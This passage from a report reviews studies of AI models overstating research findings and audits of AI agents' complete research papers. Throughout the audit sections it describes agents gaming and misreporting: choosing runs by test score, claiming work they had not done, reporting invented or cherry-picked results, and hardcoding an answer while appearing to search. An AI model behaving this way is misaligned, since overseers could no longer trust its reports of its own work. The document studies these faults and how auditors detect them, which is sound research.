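| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

In one case, a trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the weekly dose and the 26-week period.

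Asking models for accuracy usually made their summaries more likely to contain generalised conclusions. When the request included the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies", the odds of a generalised conclusion were 1.9 times as high as with the plain request (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception among the newer models. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction might work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. Another possibility is that the models wrote longer summaries when asked to be accurate. A single broad claim is enough for a summary to count as generalised, and a longer summary has more chances to include one.

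Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The difference in how often such conclusions appeared is smaller than this, because odds are not percentages. If 20% of the experts' summaries contained one, about 55% of the models' would. The comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, not the Claude models, which had stayed closest to the abstracts. Experts writing for other doctors are also probably more careful than a university press office would be.

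The overstatement was concentrated in medicine. Peters and Chin-Yee tested four older models on both medical and non-medical abstracts, and their counts imply that 88 of the 100 non-medical abstracts already contained a generalised conclusion. When simply asked for a summary, each model produced between 83 and 91 summaries of those 100 abstracts that contained one. Across all the abstracts, GPT-4 Turbo's summaries included 33 more generalised texts than the originals did, and medical abstracts accounted for 30 of that difference. Leading medical journals tend to prefer the past tense, so their abstracts contain more caution for a model to remove.

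Peters and Chin-Yee think the people who grade answers during training may prefer confident and widely applicable ones. This resembles Greenblatt's explanation for overselling, that models learn to do whatever impresses a grader. It would also fit the finding that most of the newer models generalised more than the older ones, although ChatGPT-4.5 did not.

The percentages describe models from March 2025 and earlier, which developers have since replaced, so they can't be applied to the models of 2026. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, studied the somewhat newer ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but had them judge wordings instead of writing summaries. When asked how best to report a significant result with a medium-sized effect, ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified "XYZ is an effective treatment" in 52% of its responses. Only 6% of the human participants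 chose it, while 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". Like the human participants, DeepSeek chose the more cautious wording most often.

### Results just above and below the threshold

A model can also misstate a result because it treats statistical significance as a yes-or-no verdict on whether an effect exists. McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, tested 12 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for this in August and September 2024. In one question, 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B. The answer options were that a new patient was more likely, less likely or equally likely to recover on A, or that this could not be determined. McShane and colleagues varied only the p-value and asked each version of the question 100 times.

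With no earlier evidence about the drugs, the probability that A is better is roughly

P(A is better) = 1 − p/2,

which is 97.55% for p = 0.049 and 97.45% for p = 0.051. A model might reasonably decline to choose in both cases, but it has no good reason to treat them differently. All five ChatGPT versions did, choosing A less often once the p-value had crossed 0.05. Several of them did better when the question was which drug to recommend to doctors.

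Another question needed no statistical judgement. The models had to pick the most accurate summary of a study in which patients in one group lived 8.2 months on average and those in the other lived 7.5 months. The correct answer was that the first group had lived longer, whatever the p-value. When the answer options were not explicitly limited to the people in the study, Claude 3 Sonnet reported no difference between the groups in 1,566 of about 3,000 trials, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in 770. Giving the models the American Statistical Association's warning against relying on a p-value threshold did not help and may have made their answers worse.

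This error can make a result seem weaker or stronger, so it looks more like a mistake copied from human writing than an attempt to impress. Researchers make it too. Peters and Chin-Yee list ChatGPT-4.5 among the models that overgeneralise (p = 0.047) but report no significant difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the original abstracts (p = 0.064), although the two models' rates were 41% and 40%. Neither result was significant at the stricter threshold of 0.025 that they had set for this analysis.

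### Whether spin changes what readers conclude

In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), Isabelle Boutron and colleagues tested whether overstated wording, or spin, misleads readers. They took abstracts with spin in the conclusion, all from cancer trials that had missed their main target, and wrote a second version of each without the spin. They then randomly assigned one abstract to each of 300 clinicians with research experience, such as having written trial reports. Each clinician rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

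The clinicians' average rating was 0.71 points higher with spin (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives the averages as 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without. Both groups were fairly sceptical, and the clinicians who read spin rated the trial as less rigorous. They were also more interested in reading the full article, where they could have corrected their impression.

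Japanese family doctors seem to have done better in a later trial. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues, 2019) describes how 567 of them read an abstract with or without an overstated conclusion and rated the conclusion's validity. Where the original abstract failed to report the main result properly, the researchers had added it so that a careful reader could notice the mismatch. Overall, the doctors judged validity soundly whether or not the conclusion was overstated, but 127 of the 286 who read an overstated conclusion gave it 5 or more out of 10. Doctors who had led clinical research were more likely to mark down overstated conclusions, but they also tended to mark down conclusions that were not overstated.

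Spin swayed patients more than it swayed cancer specialists. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*, showed news stories about drug studies to patients and their carers. When the stories covered late-stage randomised trials, these readers rated the treatment's benefit at 7.2 on average with spin and 4.9 without. A manager who reads summaries of AI research outside her own speciality may respond more like these readers than like the cancer specialists.

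### Models as readers of spin

In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 22 models 30 pairs of abstracts from the 2014 trial, each pair with one version containing spin and one without, and asked them the questions the clinicians had answered. Spin raised the models' ratings of the treatment's benefit by 3.38 points on average, nearly five times the shift among clinicians. Every model's ratings shifted more than the clinicians' had.

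The models could often recognise spin. When asked whether an abstract contained any, they were right 67% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. But even the models that were good at spotting spin gave the spun abstracts much higher ratings. They seem not to have used this ability unprompted, much as the models in Greenblatt's account admitted flaws only after he asked.

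Yun and colleagues reduced the shift by changing the prompt. The average shift fell to 1.14 points when they asked a model to decide whether the abstract contained spin before rating the treatment. It fell only to 1.94 when they instead told the model the correct answer about spin.

To test whether spin in an abstract carries over into a summary, Yun and colleagues had all 22 models rewrite the abstracts in plain language at a ten-year-old's reading level. Three models then rated the treatments from the rewritten versions alone. Their ratings were between 2.47 and 4.32 points higher when the original abstract contained spin, about the same gap as for the abstracts themselves. No people rated the summaries, and the gap depended more on which model did the rating than on which wrote the summary. Enough spin remained to sway another model, but the results do not show whether the summarising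 models added any of their own.

The paired abstracts also differed in content as well as tone. In one pair, the version with spin called a breast cancer treatment "as effective as" the alternative, while the neutral version called it "not more effective" and added the death rates in both groups. Part of the shift, in clinicians as well as models, may therefore be a sensible response to new facts. Yun and colleagues repeated the test on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, with neutral versions written by GPT-4o. The shift was smaller, at 1.99 points, and they had no human ratings for comparison.

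If models are swayed by spin, and a company has one model write a paper, a second review it and a third summarise the review, the paper's favourable framing could carry over into both the review and the summary.

### Whether AI-written summaries change beliefs

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 2,004 people saw mock search pages on disputed health topics. Some pages had an AI-generated summary that stressed either benefits or harms, and others had no summary. The summaries moved attitudes towards their slant by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If attitudes follow a normal distribution, this takes the average reader to about the 60th percentile of the group without a summary. Effects on people's intentions and policy support were smaller, and clear only for summaries that stressed harms.

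The trial compared a slanted summary with no summary at all, so it cannot show how much damage an overstated summary does compared with an accurate one. Peters and colleagues made a closer comparison, using single sentences. They showed 432 people and the two models 18 research conclusions phrased as generics, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". On a five-point scale of how widely the finding applied, generics scored 0.36 points higher than past-tense versions and 0.30 points higher than hedged ones.

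Hedged claims also seemed less credible to readers than generic ones, while past-tense claims seemed very slightly more credible. A model could therefore keep "reduced" instead of changing it to "reduces" without making readers trust the finding less.

Compared with laypeople, psychologists and biomedical researchers read the generic statements more narrowly, and both models read them more broadly. A researcher who approves a summary saying "the training reduces deception" may take it to mean "in our tests", while the manager who receives it may take it as a broader claim.

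### From other people's papers to an agent's own work

Nearly all of these experiments concern medicine, where researchers often state their results cautiously. In machine learning, the evidence is indirect. *SciZoom* (2026), a dataset for research on scientific summaries, includes abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use. Hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, or about one fewer in every dozen 200-word abstracts, while assertive words such as "outperform" and "demonstrate" stayed about as common. Language models may have caused the drop, but changes in writing fashion or research topics could also explain it.

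The models in these experiments were also summarising other people's papers. An agent reporting on its own work has information about failed runs that an outside summariser lacks, so it could write a more accurate account or leave out more. Any trained habit of making its own work look successful might not show when it summarises someone else's drug trial. Peters and Chin-Yee's coders compared each summary with the finished paper, so a test like theirs would not detect the omission of a run that the agent had already left out of its paper.

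## Audits of complete papers written by AI agents

An auditor can find a run that an agent left out of its paper only by looking at the agent's files. Several research groups have therefore had agents carry out whole projects, then compared the agents' files with the finished papers. In the two largest audits, most of the papers misreported the work behind them. The exact failure rates are less certain because they depend on how strict the rules were and which AI models applied them.

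### Choosing which attempt to report

Luo and colleagues tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both make several attempts at an experiment, and test scores influence which attempt they carry forward.

Ordinary projects rarely show whether a system chooses between attempts by their test scores, because an attempt that does well on the validation data, which researchers use to choose between versions, usually does well on the test data too. To separate the two, Luo and colleagues invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, which the systems' underlying models were unlikely to have seen in training. They took 20 projects with five attempts each from the logs of each system's work on the task, and made sure that the five attempts ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then copied each set and reversed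 the test scores, so that the attempt with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. The system's own scoring step chose ten times from each set, which gave 200 choices with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones.

A system that ignored the test scores would choose the same attempts either way.

| Attempt chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
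|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best training and validation scores | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| One of the three in between | 20.5% | 46.5% | 18.0% | 19.5% |
| Worst training and validation scores | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst attempt under the original scores, but chose it about half the time when that attempt was given the best test score. Agent Laboratory also chose the worst attempt more often after the change, but the increase was smaller.

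An attempt with a good validation score and a terrible test score deserves suspicion, but a careful researcher would try to find out why the scores disagreed. Switching to whichever attempt does best on the test data only hides the problem. However, Luo and colleagues created an extreme conflict between the scores. In ordinary projects the scores mostly agree, so choosing by test score would inflate the reported result by less. The experiment shows that the systems select on the test data, but not how much this exaggerates the results in a typical paper.

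The systems also chose datasets poorly. Luo and colleagues offered them 20 datasets in five levels of increasing difficulty and asked them to pick four. When the request listed the best known score on each dataset, 47% of The AI Scientist v2's picks came from the easiest level, compared with 18% when the scores were left out. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list, with or without the scores. A reader of the AI Scientist's papers would see good results on benchmarks that the system had, in effect, chosen for being easy.

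Luo and colleagues tested whether two AI research systems would pick the evaluation metric that flattered their results, and did not find that either did. They gave the systems two equally valid metrics and corrupted the test data so that one would look worse. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which metric the request mentioned first. In all 20 runs where the shape-based metric came first, it reported only that metric, even in the ten where the other metric looked better.

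In another test, Luo and colleagues secretly mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test data, so an honest method should have scored no more than about 80% or 70%, respectively. Four of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs reported 97% or more, and three of those reported 100%. This happened because the system substituted smaller or invented datasets, a habit described earlier. A reader who didn't know about the mislabelling would have seen only an excellent result.

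### What an auditor gains from the logs and code

Luo and colleagues then tested how well an LLM auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect such faults. For each of four faults, it received instructions on what to look for and 200 projects, half of which had the fault. It judged each project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

| Fault | Faulty projects caught, paper alone | Sound projects wrongly flagged, paper alone | Faulty projects caught, with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
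|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after seeing the results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The judge was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, about the same as chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. The records made selection much easier to detect because the judge could compare the reported result with attempts that the paper did not mention. But the judge still missed a third of the cases and wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the sound projects.

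Gemini 2.5 Flash was a small model even in 2025, so these figures probably understate what a good auditor could do with the records. A better auditor would improve less when given only the paper, at least at detecting selective reporting, because the paper leaves out the other attempts. Data leakage and misuse of metrics were also rare in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues inserted these faults by hand and, for leakage, edited the logs to match. Inserted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

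Two other early audits found plainly false results, according to Alfaqeeh and colleagues. Beel, Kan and Baumgart reported in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) that papers by The AI Scientist contained invented numbers, and that some of its experiments did not support its conclusions. Chen, Xiong and colleagues found in *MLR-Bench* (2025) that about 80% of the cases they inspected, all machine-learning projects by coding agents, had fabricated or invalid results. The 80% includes both fabricated results and results from unsound experiments, so it is not a rate of fabrication.

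### 135 papers on problems nobody had solved

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave agents harder and more realistic work. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. As far as they knew, nobody had published these follow-ups. They also set out what a successful paper would have to achieve.

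Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 papers. Each agent had the original paper, its code and data, and internet access. There was no time limit, and agents had eight high-end graphics processors for the six problems that needed them. If an agent stopped early, Lee and colleagues restarted it up to five times to let it check and improve its work. The agents knew the rules in advance, including that every number in the paper had to match an entry in the logs.

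An LLM judge with access to the papers, code and logs then assessed whether each paper was honest, was complete and met the scientist's conditions. None of the 135 papers passed all three tests, and 114 failed on honesty, many of them in several ways.

| Reason for failing the integrity check | Papers | Share of all 135 |
|---|---|---|
| The paper did not match the code | 90 | 67% |
| Reported numbers contradicted the evidence | 85 | 63% |
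| The agent claimed to have completed work that it had not done | 68 | 50% |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 | 17% |
| Comparisons or conclusions were misleading | 21 | 16% |
| The agent misreported the baseline results | 15 | 11% |
| The agent typed in results and presented them as computed | 2 | 1% |

Crude cheating was rare, and only two papers presented typed-in results as the output of a computation. More commonly, papers made ordinary statements about the work that the files contradicted. Most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in a sample of these papers were misattributed, so many of the wrong numbers were probably genuine but reported in the wrong place.

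The judge found misleading comparisons or conclusions, the category closest to spin, in only 21 papers, but this does not show that the agents seldom slanted their reports. The most common failures involved statements that the judge could check against a file, whereas an omission leaves no statement to check. Required files or records were also missing or unsatisfactory in 128 of the 135 submissions. The required records included a plan dated before the evaluation, separate training logs for each random seed, and a list of the work attempted. Without that list, the judge could not easily tell which experiments an agent had tried and left out.

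Lee and colleagues read 64 of the agents' transcripts to see how the failures came about. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four types of mathematical function at each of two settings, but the script that launched the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to confirm that everything had run, but the program took its list of expected runs from the launch script instead of the original plan. It therefore reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent continued to trust the program in later reviews.

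Nothing in this case suggests that the agent meant to deceive anyone. It looks like an error, but errors of this kind tend to make results look better than they are, because an agent is more likely to look for a bug in a check that fails than in one that passes. In another transcript, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that its method had missed a required target and did worse than the baseline on three other materials. It stopped trying to improve the method and wrote a paper that acknowledged these results. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure of persistence, though it was better reporting than a paper that hid the shortfall.

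### Large differences between agents

All 21 papers that passed the integrity check came from three of the nine agents.

| Agent | Papers that passed every integrity item | Papers that passed at least 90% of the items | Average share of items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 90% |
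| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 54% to 67% |

A paper failed if it fell short on a single item, which is a strict standard. If a paper had a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent items, its chance of passing all of them would be only 36% (0.95²⁰). This explains how Opus 5.5 could pass 90% of the items and still have just four acceptable papers. It doesn't explain the other six agents' results, since they failed at least a third of the items on average and none of their papers passed 90%.

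The judge, GPT-6 Astra, also wrote the papers that did best, so it was grading its own work as well as that of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Lee and colleagues had it grade every paper four times, and an item passed only if at least three of the four gradings agreed. They preferred Astra to Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge because it was more consistent. Astra reached the same integrity verdict all four times on 87% of the 52 papers used for the comparison, compared with 69% for Opus 5.5. This consistency does not rule out bias, because a judge that always favoured its own style of writing would also be consistent.

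The scientists behind the original papers partly checked the judge's verdicts. Each read three agent-written follow-ups without knowing which agent had written them, and all 41 of their points about whether the papers had met their goals matched the judge's verdicts. However, Lee and colleagues did not ask the scientists whether the papers were honest, which would have been hard to judge without going through the files, and none of the papers the scientists read was by Astra. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different judge regrade 30 of the submissions, it ranked the developers in the same order but passed twice as many papers. The differences between agents are therefore easier to trust than the figure of 114 failures.

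### Flaws that agents noticed and reported anyway

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, looked for a wider range of faults, including several forms of selective reporting. They turned published papers from seven scientific fields into 100 research tasks. Seventy were open-ended and 30 had a measurable target, such as beating the best published result. Each of eight combinations of a model and an agent program did every task once, so the percentages below are shares of 800 runs.

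| Fault | Share of the 800 runs |
|---|---|
| The agent found a critical flaw in its own review but did not correct the conclusion | 82.5% |
| The agent overclaimed and concealed negative results | 78.1% |
| The method did not support the conclusion | 77.5% |
| The code did not do what the report described | 72.1% |
| The agent left out critical limitations | 62.2% |
| The agent left contrary evidence unaddressed | 60.8% |
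| The agent made claims that could not be traced to anything it had run | 60.5% |

Invented results were less common and varied much more between systems. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 had the fewest, each with invented results in 3 of 100 runs, while Qwen3.7-Max had them in 36. Overclaiming was among the ten most frequent faults in every system. A company that chose a research agent because it never invented numbers could still receive reports that left out unfavorable results.

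One agent compared two ways of forecasting the energy a building's heating and cooling would need. It opened the abstract with the finding that a simple model had 22.4% lower error than a neural network. But the neural network had barely learned anything. It explained only 7.6% of the variation in the data, and the agent itself noted that more than 60% was typical. In the report's review section, the agent wrote that the comparison model was "almost certainly broken" and called the headline finding "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a simpler comparison with very little extra code, but it did neither.

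The report contained all the information a patient reader needed to reject its main claim, but a manager who read only the abstract would have believed it. The models that Gunsilius and colleagues tested for false findings similarly put corrected p-values deep in the report and left them out of the opening. Fei and colleagues think the agent program could fix part of this by refusing to accept a report until the agent has changed either the result or the claim, though that would work only when the agent has written the flaw down.

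Agents with a measurable target sometimes pursued the score instead of doing the task as intended. In one task, an agent had to search for a setting that would reduce errors in a quantum computer. The program it submitted contained a real search, but the search was switched off by default, and the program returned an answer that the agent had stored in advance. The agent explained this in a code comment, but someone who checked only the score would have assumed that the search had just run.

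An AI judge assigned the labels. It could open the files and run code, and had to back each fault with specific evidence, such as a line in a log. Three human experts labelled 50 of the runs for comparison. About 85% of the faults that the judge reported in these runs were also on the experts' list, and it found about 81% of the faults that the experts did. Its false alarms and misses therefore nearly cancel. If the experts were right and the 50 runs were typical, the true number of faults across the 800 runs would be about

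0.854 / 0.807 ≈ 1.06

times the number that the judge reported. That is reassuring about the total, but Fei and colleagues do not give the agreement for individual faults. A judge might be reliable about code that does something different from the report and much less so about whether a limitation was critical enough to mention. The experts had also refined the categories on the same 50 runs, which may make the agreement look better than it would on new ones.

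The judge reported an average of 16 different faults per run, out of a possible 45. A checklist this detailed can catch minor faults, so the 78% of reports that overclaimed were not necessarily useless. Fei and colleagues do not separate reports that slightly overstated a minor result from those that reversed the main finding.

Fei and colleagues argue that stronger models are unlikely to eliminate unsupported claims, because these were about equally common in all eight systems and an agent can catch them by comparing its report with its own files. Lee and colleagues' results cast doubt on this. Claude Opus 4.8 took part in both audits and failed Lee and colleagues' integrity check on all 15 of its papers, but GPT-6 Astra, which Fei and colleagues did not test, failed on only four. Unless the judge's possible bias towards its own work explains most of that gap, newer models can do much better.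 Lee and colleagues had also told every agent to make its numbers match the logs, but this was evidently not enough for the weaker agents, since six of the nine still did not produce one paper that passed.

### The best of many near-identical runs

The clearest case of cherry-picking comes from InnovationEval, a test of whether AI agents can do AI research. Owen (2026) describes it in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by the research institute Epoch AI. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Without the selection that the task didn't allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

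This is the same fault as reporting the best of ten repeat runs in the worked example of the deception tests, but choosing the best run separately for each dataset makes it worse. Suppose that an agent makes n equally good runs and tests each on d datasets, and that luck moves every score independently with a standard deviation of σ. If the agent reports the one run with the best average, good luck on one dataset partly cancels bad luck on another, and the average is too high by

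E(n) × σ / √d,

where E(n) is the expected advantage of the best of n draws, about 1.54 for ten runs. If it instead takes the best run for each dataset, nothing cancels and the average is too high by E(n) × σ. With ten runs, four datasets and a standard deviation of 2 points, the exaggeration is 1.5 points in the first case and 3.1 in the second. A reader would also assume that one model had achieved all four scores, when there may be no such model.

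An auditor could trace every number in such a table to a matching log file and still miss the problem unless they noticed how many other runs the logs contained.

The agents' transcripts show that they were aware of the selection, so plain error is a poor explanation. But being aware of it does not mean they thought it was wrong. The American psychologists who admitted to reporting only the studies that worked tended to defend the practice, and an agent that learned to write papers from human examples may have picked up the same attitude. The behaviour is equally consistent with a habit of making work look successful.

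### Why these rates cannot stand beside the human ones

| Audit | What the auditors examined | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 200 choices by each of two systems, with reversed test scores | Choosing the attempt with the best test score and the worst other scores | 10% and 49% |
| MLR-Bench | Machine-learning projects by coding agents | Fabricated or invalid results | About 80% of the cases inspected |
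| Lee and colleagues | 135 papers by nine agents, with code and logs | Falling short on any integrity item | 84% (114 papers) |
| Fei and colleagues | 800 runs by eight systems, with all their files | Overclaiming and concealing negative results | 78% |
| InnovationEval | Agents' research submissions and transcripts | Reporting the best run for each dataset with little or no disclosure | Reported as a pattern, without a rate |

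The 84% and the 8.3% of Dutch researchers who admitted to fabricating or falsifying data within three years measure different things, so they don't show that agents are ten times as dishonest as people. The 84% is the share of papers in which a judge with all the files found at least one discrepancy, and many of those discrepancies would not be misconduct if a person were responsible. For example, a researcher who changed a setting in the code and forgot to update the methods section would have a paper that did not match its code, but she could truthfully say in a survey that she had never falsified anything.

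Human papers would probably do badly under a similar rule. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a check of about 250,000 p-values in psychology papers, in which roughly half of the papers had at least one p-value inconsistent with the other statistics reported. That check covered only one type of error and used only the papers. An auditor who also had the authors' code, logs and abandoned analyses would surely find more.

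The auditor's own mistakes matter as well. If a share π of papers involve selection after the results were known, the share f that an auditor flags is

f = (share of faulty papers caught) × π + (share of sound papers flagged) × (1 − π).

With the logs and code, the judge that Luo and colleagues tested caught 67% of these cases and wrongly flagged 27% of the sound projects, so

π = (f − 0.27) / 0.40.

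If the judge flagged 35% of an agent's papers, the true rate of selective reporting would be about 20%. If it flagged 27%, there might be none. When given only the paper, which is usually all that human researchers publish, the same judge caught 32% of papers with selective reporting and wrongly flagged 25% of those without it. The 0.40 in the formula becomes 0.07, and an error of one percentage point in f changes the estimate of π by 14 points. Comparing agents' papers that come with full records to human papers that don't would therefore be very weak evidence of which group reports more selectively.

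The audits also examined agents' papers as the agents left them. Human papers are usually published only after co-authors, reviewers and editors have had a chance to object, and the weakest are never published. For a fair comparison, auditors would give human researchers the same 15 problems, record everything they ran, and collect their drafts before anyone else corrected them. The same judge would then grade both sets of papers without knowing who wrote which. Each follow-up could take a scientist months. Auditors could more quickly apply the rules to finished human projects with public code and logs, but people who release such records are probably more careful than most.

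## Case reports from research projects run by AI agents

A case report covers one project from the first plan to the finished write-up, so it can show when the agent went wrong and what information it had at the time. An audit can establish that a paper contradicts its own code, but a count of such papers doesn't include those details.

A case report can't show how common a problem is. If someone finds no cherry-picking in three closely studied projects, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate is still about 63%, even assuming the projects are typical. Case reports are more useful for refuting claims that something always happens, since one good counterexample is enough.

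### Agents that gave up their best claims

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

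The first question was whether the "personas" of language models (their stable patterns of behaviour) can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing a model's weights. The second was how to build an alarm that warns when a certain type of model for tables of data, such as clinical records, has become less accurate on new data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, processors for experiments and internet access. It could also submit drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished PDF.

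Before sharing any results, Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators what they expected to find in the agents' records. Seven of 11 expected p-hacking or cherry-picking, and four expected an agent to misreport or lie about an experiment. The team then read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had committed. They found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. Both agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results.

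The personas agent had planned to lead with the claim that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviour, but dropped it after an early test showed no such effect. Later it gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the comparison overturned the paper's headline claim. The agent working on the alarm rejected one idea after another and settled on a paper reporting a negative result. When a replication on a second model seemed to reverse that result, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Checking the reversal was better than looking for bugs only in disappointing results, although the apparent reversal threatened what was by then the paper's main claim.

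Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex program. That agent also registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding.

### Overclaiming a negative result

The original authors rejected both papers by Opus 4.8, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the alarm paper, objected most to its central conclusion. The agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none of them helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The negative conclusion is still an overclaim, and it could do as much harm as a false success if a company abandoned a promising line of safety research because of it.

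The paper also proposed an alternative alarm that used only the model's predictions. It beat two established methods on data that the agent had altered artificially. On data that had changed naturally, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the paper did not compare it with the established methods on that data. The agent had also written its own version of one established method, although the original code was public, so the comparison may have been unfair to that method.

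David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, thought its results clearly came from "post hoc choices". The five main traits looked hand-picked, and the results did not hold when the agent expanded the set to ten. The agent also trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting words from a matching list, which could make its control over the model look better than it was.

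These criticisms are consistent with a clean record on cherry-picking because Kirgis and colleagues were looking only for reward hacking, which they defined as a paper deceiving a reviewer into giving a high score to a marketable but unsupported result. An agent could choose its traits badly, or choose them after seeing some results, without meeting that definition. Some of the collaborators argued that settling too early on a negative result was itself similar to reward hacking.

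The AI reviewers that the agents consulted had already raised many of the same problems.

| Problem | Original author's review | Agent's final self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of traits | They "appear hand-picked" | They are the "friendliest possible case" |
| Word lists as a measure | The measure is weak and possibly circular | A fixed list may detect the topic of a text instead of its verbosity |
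| Claim that no internal signal can help | It is "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts | Six hand-designed statistics cannot establish it |
| Agent's own versions of rival methods | The agent should compare its version with the original | Beating them means less than beating the released code |

The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of running better experiments. Nguyen praised the alarm paper's honesty and thought it overstated some of its limitations. Africa found the personas paper so hedged that he had trouble telling what the agent had done. A patient expert could find the main problems in either paper, but someone who read only the alarm paper's introduction would have seen the unsupported negative claim presented as one of its major contributions.

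The logs also show how hard each agent had looked, which matters a great deal when judging a negative result. The alarm agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before its original deadline. The personas agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but stopped exploring after five hours because the first one showed some promise. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A reader who assumed that an agent had searched for six days and found nothing would give its conclusion too much weight.

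In one mild case of favourable emphasis, both agents consulted outside AI review tools and cited the most lenient tool's verdict as important context in their final reports. That tool had recommended accepting early drafts, while the others were far more critical.

These projects show that agents don't always oversell their results, but not that Opus 4.8 is a careful reporter. In the audit by Lee and colleagues, all 15 of the same model's papers failed the integrity check. The set-up may explain some of the difference. In these projects, a critical reviewer read successive drafts and accepted none of them. If training has taught a model to satisfy whoever grades its work, it should write cautiously for a reviewer who penalizes unsupported claims. The main agent also had instructions to double-check its helpers' work, and it caught all five cases in which the log readers found that a helper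 had invented or misrepresented a result.

The auditors also looked for different things. Lee and colleagues' judge compared each paper with its files item by item, whereas Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the team spent over a hundred hours on the logs. They acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on whether AI will soon improve itself, which might have led them to judge the research harshly but gave them no obvious reason to overlook cherry-picking.

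### Nine agents with a score to raise

The pressure was different in a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, because the agents had a number to improve. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovers,

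PGR = (a − a_weak) / (a_strong − a_weak),

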